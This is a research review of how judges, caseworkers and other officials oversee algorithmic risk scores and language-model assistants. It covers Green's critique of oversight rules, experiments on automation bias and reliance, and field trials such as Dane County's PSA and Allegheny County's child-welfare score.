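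The official who is accountable for a system also does not have to review each case. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed to secure either accurate decisions or individual dignity. He proposes involving people "before, after, and above the loop". A minister can be accountable for buying a fraud model without reviewing any individual cases, but a claimant who has something to explain still needs a person to talk to.

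### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions or give people rights against them, 14 emphasise the reviewer's discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None requires an agency to test how well people work with an algorithm before putting the algorithm into use.

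Green's first complaint is that a promise of oversight makes poor systems seem acceptable. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS but allowed judges to use it as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Green sees a contradiction, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so. He may overstate the contradiction, since a factor can tip a decision without determining it. But the court did rely on judges' discretion to deal with the system's flaws, without evidence that judges could detect them.

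He also argues that oversight shifts blame onto front-line staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief called the investigation sloppy and said facial recognition had not failed. Yet by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he was among those responsible for using it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly criticises human "scapegoating", since failures are often outside the reviewer's control.

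Green's argument is open to some reasonable objections. Ten of his 41 documents are about American risk tools that he chose because they were controversial, so his totals do not show how common each approach is worldwide. He shows that agencies and courts cite oversight when they defend their systems, but not that they would have rejected those systems without it. Blame can also be shared, since the Detroit officers could have investigated properly even though their chief should not have given them such an unreliable tool.

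Green examined the EU's AI Act as a proposal, and it has since changed. The duties in the adopted version move some responsibility from front-line staff to people above them, but an agency can meet those duties without showing that its reviewers catch errors.

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm publicly, with evidence that any planned oversight works, before they may use it. He does not want algorithms to run unsupervised, and he accepts that better design could improve human oversight, though how far is an open empirical question. He thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be unjust however accurate they were, even with perfect reviewers.

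### Could consistent machine decisions be fairer?

A rule engine or risk score gives two people with the same recorded facts the same result, but human officials often don't. Huq's main example is federal sentencing in the United States, where judges once had to follow guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges increased sharply. One study found that a defendant could receive a sentence six months longer if assigned to a harsh judge. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew.

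This is evidence that discretion can make outcomes depend on luck, but not quite evidence of error, because there is no agreed correct sentence to measure against. Huq acknowledges that deciding whether a disparity is unjustified requires some view of why the state punishes. A judge who gives a shorter sentence to a defendant caring for a disabled child may be responding to a difference that the guidelines left out.

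A consistent system can also treat everyone badly. Robodebt applied the same false assumption about fortnightly income to everyone whose pay it averaged. Consistent errors are easier to correct, because an agency can fix them all by changing the program, whereas it would have to retrain or replace a thousand prejudiced officials one by one. But somebody must first discover the error and want to fix it.

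Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more generally to arguments that start from how bad human decisions are. They argue that judging people involves emotional and moral considerations, so the failings of human officials alone do not show that a machine would do better. Huq partly agrees. He considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, which include much of what courts do. For other decisions, he suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by a tool that meets proper technical standards and doesn't rely on flawed data. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his conclusion more neutrally, as a right to better decisions from either people or machines.

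Adding human reviewers to a consistent system brings back some of the variation it removed, because two claimants with the same unusual problem may get officials who respond differently. Courts have long dealt with such variation by giving reasons and following precedent. If an official had to record why she departed from the system's output, and her colleagues had to consider that reason in later cases, the next person with the same problem would have a good chance of being treated the same way.

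## How reviewers respond to machine advice in experiments

In a working court or agency, it is hard to tell whether reviewers notice a decision aid's errors, because usually nobody knows which outputs are wrong. An experimenter knows which are wrong, and can show the same case to some people with the aid's output and to others without it. But participants are often members of the public deciding cases that affect nobody.

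Researchers have described four ways people respond badly to machine advice. Two are automation bias, which the AI Act expects overseers to be aware of, and anchoring, a risk in the way probation officers used OxRec. Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it agrees with what the reviewer already believed, such as a stereotype about an ethnic group. Undue distrust, often called algorithm aversion, means rejecting a program's advice despite clear evidence that the program is more accurate than people. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats algorithm aversion as the opposite of automation bias, since it leads to too little compliance instead of too much.

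How often a reviewer agrees with the aid cannot reveal which of these is at work, so each needs its own test:

| Tendency | Experiment | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Some reviewers get wrong advice and others get none, with a file that contains the right answer | Reviewers who saw the advice make more mistakes |
| Anchoring | Everyone gets the same file and a number they know to be random | Higher numbers lead to higher estimates |
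| Selective adherence | Reviewers get identical advice about people from different groups | They follow it more often when it fits a stereotype |
| Undue distrust | Reviewers get advice with a better record than their own | They depart from it and do worse than if they had followed it |

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, shows how to measure two of these. Participants estimated a percentage on their own and later with an AI prediction. The researchers counted automation bias when the first estimate was on the right side of a threshold but the AI's prediction and the participant's assisted estimate were both on the wrong side. They measured reliance on the AI's number as:

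reliance = |revised − first| / (|revised − advice| + |revised − first|)

If a probation officer estimates someone's risk at 20%, sees a score of 40% and changes her estimate to 35%, her reliance on the score is 15 / (5 + 15) = 0.75. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and 1 would mean she adopted it. The formula can't show whether she was wrong to change her estimate, because 40% may be the better estimate.

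### Experiments with scores and recommendations

Early experiments on criminal risk scores suggested that people used them too little. In a 2019 study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. The same year, Green and Chen found in *Disparate Interactions* that people who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than people who did not, but significantly less accurately than the score alone. The score reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, though its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

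Those participants only had to make predictions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports an experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made decisions about pretrial release and loans. Seeing a risk score made them give risk more weight relative to other considerations, in a way that could widen racial disparities. According to GovTech, a news site about public-sector technology, they did not seem to realise that their thinking had shifted. This effect is distinct from the four tendencies. A judge could read the score correctly, predict more accurately because of it, and still detain someone she would otherwise have released, because the form puts a number on the risk of flight but not on the loss of the defendant's job.

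Studies of officials and other professionals have produced mixed results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants who were told the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who were told it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the stated source.

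The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and it also found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The finding on automation bias shows only that participants did not trust a machine more than an expert. They may have trusted both too much.

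In an American experiment published in 2020, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges a hypothetical sentencing case. Adding the same risk assessment made judges more likely to imprison a relatively poor defendant and less likely to imprison a relatively affluent one. The judges apparently interpreted the assessment differently depending on whom it described, which resembles selective adherence.

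Discriminatory advice is hard to detect one case at a time, as with the Dutch risk classifier. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, a person working with an AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* two details that matter for legal work: the losses came in decision tasks, while content creation tasks showed gains, and the average loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. The comparison is also demanding, because a caseworker with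 an aid can do worse than the aid alone and still do better than she would have without it.

### Law students checking default judgments

The experiment closest to a court reviewing language-model output concerns debt collection in Los Angeles. If a defendant does not respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, and the court must check that the company's documents meet the legal requirements. Staff have about four minutes per case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 judgments that the court had granted. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

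The researchers then built an assistant on the language model GPT-4.1. It recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and cites passages in the case file, after checking that the quoted words appear there. The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Everyone had up to ten minutes per case.

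Averaged across seven requirements, students without the assistant were right 88.4% of the time and students with it 93.7%. Those with the assistant also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The assistant alone would have scored about 92.7%, so most of the gain could have come from accepting its recommendations. The students who used it scored about one percentage point higher than that, so they may have corrected some of its mistakes, but this difference was not statistically significant.

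The gain in accuracy was mostly a reduction in false alarms. Each group made 1,428 decisions about individual requirements, and the assisted group got about 75 more of them right. Only 89 of each group's decisions involved a real defect. Unassisted students caught 67 of these defects and assisted students caught 75. Six of the eight additional catches came from one requirement, that the company must not request more than it had originally claimed. Assisted students caught one fewer defect on the requirement for evidence of the debtor's address.

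For a debtor who never appears in court, catching defects matters more than avoiding false alarms. The assistant might help catch defects more in the real court than in the experiment, because the unassisted students were already much stricter than the court's staff. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment, and the court had rejected none of them. But a clerk with four minutes has less time than the students had to open the cited pages.

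Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes. On nearly every requirement, though, they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that unassisted students had judged correctly. This is automation bias on a small scale, but the benefit from the assistant's correct recommendations outweighed it.

### When the reviewer cannot easily check the answer

Recchia and colleagues studied a harder situation than that of a clerk comparing a date in a recommendation with a date in a contract. Their reviewers knew little about the subject, and the model was right 75% of the time. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers.

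In the first study, 192 people recruited online gave an initial answer and then questioned GPT-3.5, an early language model, before answering again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. They moved towards the model's answer whether or not it was right. On average, the odds they gave that answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Someone who first gave the model's answer a 50% chance of being right would end at about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

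Each of the 192 participants faced exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them (38%) ended with the right answer. But in 20 of those 72 cases, the model had produced arguments for the right answer during the conversation. In only 40 of the 72, the participant drew out a contradiction, worked out the answer by probing the model, or did both. Contradictions will become harder to find as models become more consistent, even if they are consistently wrong.

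The second study gave reviewers much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, showed them GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions, and asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes. The freelancers still averaged between 73% and 74% accuracy, no better than the model. After their research they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and a reviewer who verifies those may conclude that the whole answer is sound.

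Seeing the answer may not be the only cause, because the same web searches could have misled people who had not seen it. Ten other people researched the questions without any AI and averaged 73%, about the same as the main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had seen the model's answers. The researchers did not assign these ten people at random, and ten is too few to show that seeing an answer holds good researchers back, but the possibility is worth testing properly.

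An earlier, more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people working with a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants had probably done well by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. On factual questions, those who had longer conversations with the model did worse. Deferring only on what one doesn't know helps less as models learn more facts. It should remain more useful for a benefits caseworker who can telephone the claimant, because no model's training data includes what she learns from the call.

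### Are fluent drafts checked less?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether reviewers check a well-written draft less carefully than a clumsy one. Such a test would put the same legal error into two versions of a judgment and compare how many judges found it in each.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) offers suggestive evidence from Poland, where language models attempted the qualifying exam for the National Board of Appeal, which included writing judgments. GPT-4.1's drafts read almost like a professional lawyer's work, and the examiners at first thought they looked legally valid. But the models had cited statutes that did not exist and applied real provisions to irrelevant points. The examiners were there to mark the drafts, so they had more reason to look past a good first impression than a judge with a full caseload would.

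How a tool presents its output may affect whether a reviewer returns to the source. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints with either AI-generated summaries or AI highlighting in the text. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting cut the time students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps readers in the original document, where they can see the words around each marked passage. Summaries did save time for the Home Office's asylum caseworkers. Perhaps the students still read the complaints in full, or perhaps summaries help more with long interview transcripts.

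Lawyers face a related problem when courts require them to review AI-assisted filings. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer's certificate shows that a review took place, but that the review's effectiveness depends on failure rates nobody has measured. The lawyer has to decide whether to focus on the quotations, the description of each precedent or the reasoning, without knowing where the tool tends to fail.

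### Testing the remedies

Agencies often respond to automation bias by asking for explanations of the output, but the studies Green collected suggest that explanations can backfire. Worledge and colleagues also note that a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. They consider explanations more promising when they point to evidence the reviewer can check, so they designed their assistant to cite such evidence. Their experiment cannot show how much the citations contributed, because no group received the recommendations without them.

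Reviewers were better at spotting errors when they saw the case for both sides. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before questioning it. Their odds on the model's preferred answer rose about 2.9-fold, compared with 5-fold in the other group, and they were more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers found no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and the participants' stated probabilities were less well calibrated. The gain in accuracy when the model was wrong came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. An agency could try this cheaply by having a model write the best case for granting a claim as well as for refusing it.

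A list of research questions, by contrast, lowered reviewers' agreement with the model without helping them catch more of its errors. In the second study, half the freelancers received questions, written by the model, that they could investigate to check its answer. They moved towards its wrong answers as much as the other half did, but less towards its right ones. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be useful. An agency that looked only at how often its staff disagreed with the model might have counted this as a success.

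Some evidence from outside law supports asking reviewers for their own judgment first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before relying on an AI, using a task about healthier meals. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, though participants liked them less. An initial judgment is not enough by itself, since everyone in both studies by Recchia and colleagues gave one, and they still moved towards the model's wrong answers.

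A general warning did not solve the problem either. The freelancers knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". This gave them no way to know which answers to doubt. The researchers did not include a group without the warning, so it may have helped a little. Even freelancers who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer became more confident in the model's wrong answers after doing research.

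Training can change how officials use a tool, but whether it helps them find errors is less clear. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. One received JudgeGPT, a legal assistant built on GPT-4 models, with training in how to use it and verify its answers. Another received JudgeGPT with a general course on law and technology, and a third took the general course without the tool. The JudgeGPT training increased use of the tool fourfold. It also moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to verify, and towards tasks such as improving their own text.

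Districts with more of the specifically trained judges resolved more cases, by 6.3% at the median level of exposure, and appeals fell slightly. Neither figure measures how often judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes, and a litigant may not recognise an error well enough to appeal. The researchers also used a GPT model to compare the quality of judgments from before and after the training. Its assessments matched those of experienced Pakistani lawyers about 71% of the time, almost as often as the lawyers agreed with each other, but it may rate prose like its own more highly. The training probably reduced the risk of error mainly by steering judges towards safer tasks. Training can also increase that risk, as when Dutch probation officers were told that their own judgment was no better than tossing a coin.

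*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research in which making reviewers answer to other people for their decisions reduced automation bias, and evidence that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. It probably matters a great deal which decisions reviewers must justify. An officer who has to give reasons only when she overrides a score has an incentive to agree with it, like the referees in Nevada's plan. If she had to justify every conclusion with evidence from the file, agreeing would take as much effort as disagreeing.

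## How judges and caseworkers use risk scores in practice

Researchers have also studied officials deciding real cases, though in the field they seldom know which decisions were right.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

The first randomised trial of a risk score in working courtrooms took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there (formally a court commissioner) sees people shortly after arrest and chooses between two main conditions of release: a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court and costs nothing, or cash bail, which the person must deposit before going free.

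From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge a PSA printout only if the case number was even. The printout contained scores for the person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime, along with a recommendation that the judge could ignore. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family or criminal history.

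In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year. Judges set signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without the PSA and 705 of the 948 with it. The researchers found that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It may have made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky, but the researchers treat this evidence as only suggestive.

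Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including recommendations the judge never saw:

| PSA's recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
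| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| **Agreement** | | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

Judges who saw the PSA recommendation agreed with it 75.5% of the time, compared with 69.9% for judges who had not seen it, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who had the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but that figure matches the rate for judges without it.

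### What detained people would have done

When a court does not release someone, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains it with loans in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. When a loan officer and the software disagree about an applicant, the lender learns who was right only if the officer makes the loan. If the officer refuses, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

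No one knows how people given cash bail in Dane County would have behaved on a signature bond. People with the same score who did get a signature bond may be a poor guide, since the judge may have set bail because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat described in the police officer's account.

Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this assumption by using the random assignment. They count two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court, which the court can observe. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have attended on a signature bond, which it cannot. Since case numbers determined who got the PSA, the share of people who would attend on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. Each of those people gets either a signature bond, in which case the court sees them attend, or needless cash bail. If one group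 has fewer visible successes, it must therefore have that many more needless bails:

change in false positives = − (change in people who got a signature bond and attended)

In early counts published by Imai and colleagues, 487 of 943 people (51.6%) in cases without the PSA got a signature bond and attended court, compared with 484 of 948 (51.1%) in cases with it. Needless cash bail was therefore about 0.6 points more common with the PSA. The share who got a signature bond and missed court also rose, from 23.1% to 23.3%. Together, these changes add up to 0.8 points more errors with the PSA, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their fuller analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant effect on errors, whether they looked at missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

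The method measures the difference in needless bails between the two groups but not the total in either. It also assumes that seeing the PSA in one case does not affect how the judge decides the next. This may not hold, because judges who saw the PSA in half their cases could have started to apply its approach in the other half, which would make its effect look smaller. The researchers limited the analysis to first arrests partly for this reason, and they cite evidence that earlier cases did not influence later ones.

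It is harder to judge how the PSA would have done alone, because judges made every decision. In 89 cases, the PSA recommended a signature bond but a judge without the printout set cash bail, so the outcome on a signature bond is unknown. The researchers therefore calculated the range of results consistent with the data. Throughout that range, the PSA alone would have produced substantially more needless cash bail than the judges did. For missed court dates, the judges were clearly better if one needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, neither was clearly better. Llama 3, a language model that they gave the same facts about each person, was also harsher than the judges.

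*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports on the complete trial, in which the PSA did change judges' decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58% when she did not. But across everyone in the two groups, new crime was almost the same with the PSA (28%) as without it (27%). Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

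Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons. People with high and low PSA scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates, so the tool gave judges little useful information. Bail may also have made little difference, since they estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, even a perfect score could not have prevented much crime by improving bail decisions.

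The county began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*), four years before the final report.

### Kentucky and Virginia

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that judges changed the bail they set, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. The change faded as judges returned to their old habits, and missed court dates and pretrial crime increased a little. She found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differences in regional trends.

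Albright also studied Kentucky but reached a different conclusion about race. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises her 2019 paper as finding that the gap between Black and white defendants widened for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, so white defendants were more likely to benefit from its lenient advice. Judges also overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants. Stevenson's adjustment for regional trends may remove much of the first effect, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. But the regional difference still disadvantages Black defendants in counties where judges ignored the tool.

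Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the score behind it. Kentucky's judges already saw risk scores before June 2011, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). From that month they also received a recommendation if the score was below a cut-off. This let Albright compare cases just below the cut-off with those just above it, before and after the change. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off.

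She thinks this happens because judges who release someone on the tool's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime, and so take less of the blame. If she is right, a recommendation can change decisions even when it gives the judge no new information about the defendant.

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The score's influence declined over time. Judges often departed from its advice and were especially lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky because of their age. Judges may have considered young people less blameworthy, but that would not explain why departures from the tool's advice tended to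 mean longer sentences for Black defendants, a pattern Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report from the same study.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice to divert people from prison. In the simulation, sentences were shorter, fewer people were imprisoned, and reoffending rose slightly. They assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so this result is more tentative than the Dane County comparison.

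### Which judges improve on the score

An average across judges can hide large differences between them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied individual judges using pretrial decisions from an American city, starting in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Cases went to judges at random, so the defendants released by a lenient judge included the kind of people a strict colleague would have detained. Comparing the two judges' cases gives some evidence of what the strict judge's detainees would have done if released.

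Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the sample at 62 judges, so the better group is about six people.

The better judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. This supports the premise that a reviewer may have information the system lacks, but most of these judges used such information badly. Showing judges how their own overrides turned out, at least for the people they released, might help them learn which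 facts deserve more weight, but the study did not test this.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) also used differences in leniency between judges to study bail. They trained a classifier and estimated that using it to decide releases could cut crime, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or detention by up to 41.9%. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. These results conflict with those from Dane County, where the judges outperformed the PSA. The most likely explanation is that the tools differ, since the PSA is a short points scale that sorted people poorly in that county. The classifier's gains were estimated in a simulation, not measured in court.

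### A software fault in Allegheny County

The clearest evidence so far of reviewers compensating for a faulty score comes from child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected neglect or abuse, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report (send it for investigation). Since August 2016, a tool has shown the worker a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the child will be reported again or placed outside the home. The highest placement scores are labelled "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate those reports.

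For some time after the launch, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some families got the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

The workers used the tool. Before the mandatory label existed, they screened in 58% of the cases that would have qualified for it, and afterwards they screened in 71% of such cases. But they followed the label less often when it was wrong, screening in 57% of the cases that carried it by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases that carried it.

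Workers did better still when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families who were screened in, and for 15% of the others in that range. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

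These results do not show that anyone noticed the fault. A worker who ignored the score and listened carefully to the caller would also have screened in more of the underestimated families, because their situations were worse. Whether the worker spotted the error makes no difference to the family, but it matters a lot to the county, because workers who do not notice the error cannot report the broken query. A "wrong" score here also means one that differs from what the tool should have shown, and the intended score may itself have been a poor prediction.

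De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well because they could see the correct records in the county's database, had time to look at them, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. The tool gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have helped the workers find the fault, but it might equally have discouraged them from checking the records. The study could not separate these causes, and it does not show whether staff hired after the launch would do as well.

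### Race and discretion in child welfare

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied the same tool and concluded that workers reduced the racial disparity it would have produced alone. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the work:

| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
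|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers' gap was much smaller than the tool's, but nearly the same as before they had the tool. They seem to have kept the tool's larger disparity out of their decisions. The simulation may also exaggerate the contrast, because it screens in every child rated high risk. That is 58% of all children, far more than the workers screened in. A stricter threshold would have given a different gap.

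It is unclear whether the workers were more accurate than the tool. In the first analysis, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion from either result, and they point out that workers are not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

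*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. The researchers suggest that a low score gave workers a benchmark to use in place of a stereotype, which would be the opposite of selective adherence. They caution that the result may not hold for other families or for workers with different beliefs and training.

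### Do reviewers over-rely on scores?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and see no evidence of over-reliance. Laboratory findings are less reassuring. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, for instance, people judging legal cases were more accurate if they decided before seeing wrong advice from an AI. Dutch probation officers' final judgments matched OxRec's risk category in 78% of cases.

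Some of this conflict comes from reading too much into agreement rates. Judges in Dane County agreed with the PSA in 70% of cases without seeing it, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for OxRec.

Even judges who rarely follow a risk tool can follow it when it is wrong. In Dane County, showing judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) raised their agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points and left their error rate about the same. Because there were only two possible decisions, about half of the extra agreement must have been with wrong recommendations. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that when the PSA changed judges' minds, they could not tell its good recommendations from its bad ones.

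Shawn Bushway and colleagues (2012) tested the effect of wrong advice in court more directly, using mistakes that people in Maryland had made when calculating recommended sentences. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, judges discounted recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to go along with ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. Experienced judges can evidently be misled, at least by recommendations that are too low.

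Professional experience probably explains why officials change their decisions less than volunteers do. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia returned to their established habits. But officials who resist advice don't necessarily recognise when it is wrong, and most of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did no better than the algorithm when they overrode it.

How easily people can spot the error seems to matter more. Allegheny's workers could find the correct record in a database they already used, but probation officers could not see that two of OxRec's formulas had been swapped. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly note that researchers have mostly found automation bias where people could in principle check the answer, as in aircraft cockpits or medical diagnosis, and algorithm aversion where they had to forecast behaviour. Judges' resistance to risk scores is therefore weak evidence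 that they would resist a wrong summary of a file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review does not cover tools that summarise files, and nearly all its evidence is American.

The burden of disagreeing with a tool probably matters as well. Dane County's judges could ignore the PSA freely, but Dutch officers had to justify departing from OxRec, and Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label. Albright explains the Kentucky results in a similar way, since following the tool protected judges from blame.

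Workload is the explanation with the least field evidence. Laboratory studies suggest that time pressure increases over-reliance, but none of these field studies compared officials with different amounts of time per case. An agency that assigns cases at random could test this by checking its own records to see whether staff agree with the score more often on their busiest days.

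## Why a validated score can fail in use

A validation study tests a score on people from one place and period whose outcomes were later recorded. An agency that adopts the score uses it on other people, and the score transfers if it performs about as well on them. It has to rank people in the right order, which AUC measures, and its stated percentages have to match how often the outcome occurs, which is called calibration. Quite often, a score still ranks the new people well but its percentages are no longer accurate.

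### What changes between the test and the real cases

A formula built on prisoners may not work when it is used on suspects who have never been to prison. AUC can also fall when nothing is wrong with the formula, if the people being scored are more alike and therefore harder to rank.

The base rate, the share of people with the outcome, may also differ between testing and use. Agencies often build test files from past investigations, which staff opened because something looked wrong, so fraud is more common in those files than among claimants in general.

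Staff may record a variable differently than in the data behind the score. Dutch probation officers, for example, counted volunteers as employed, which was not the practice in OxRec's Swedish data. If an office's recording habits raise everyone's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and only the percentages are wrong. If officers in the office differ in how they record the variable, the ranking also becomes less accurate.

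The link between an input and the outcome can change. For example, past missed court dates may predict future ones less well once a court starts sending reminders. The agency's software may also differ from the model that researchers tested, as happened when OxRec's formulas were swapped.

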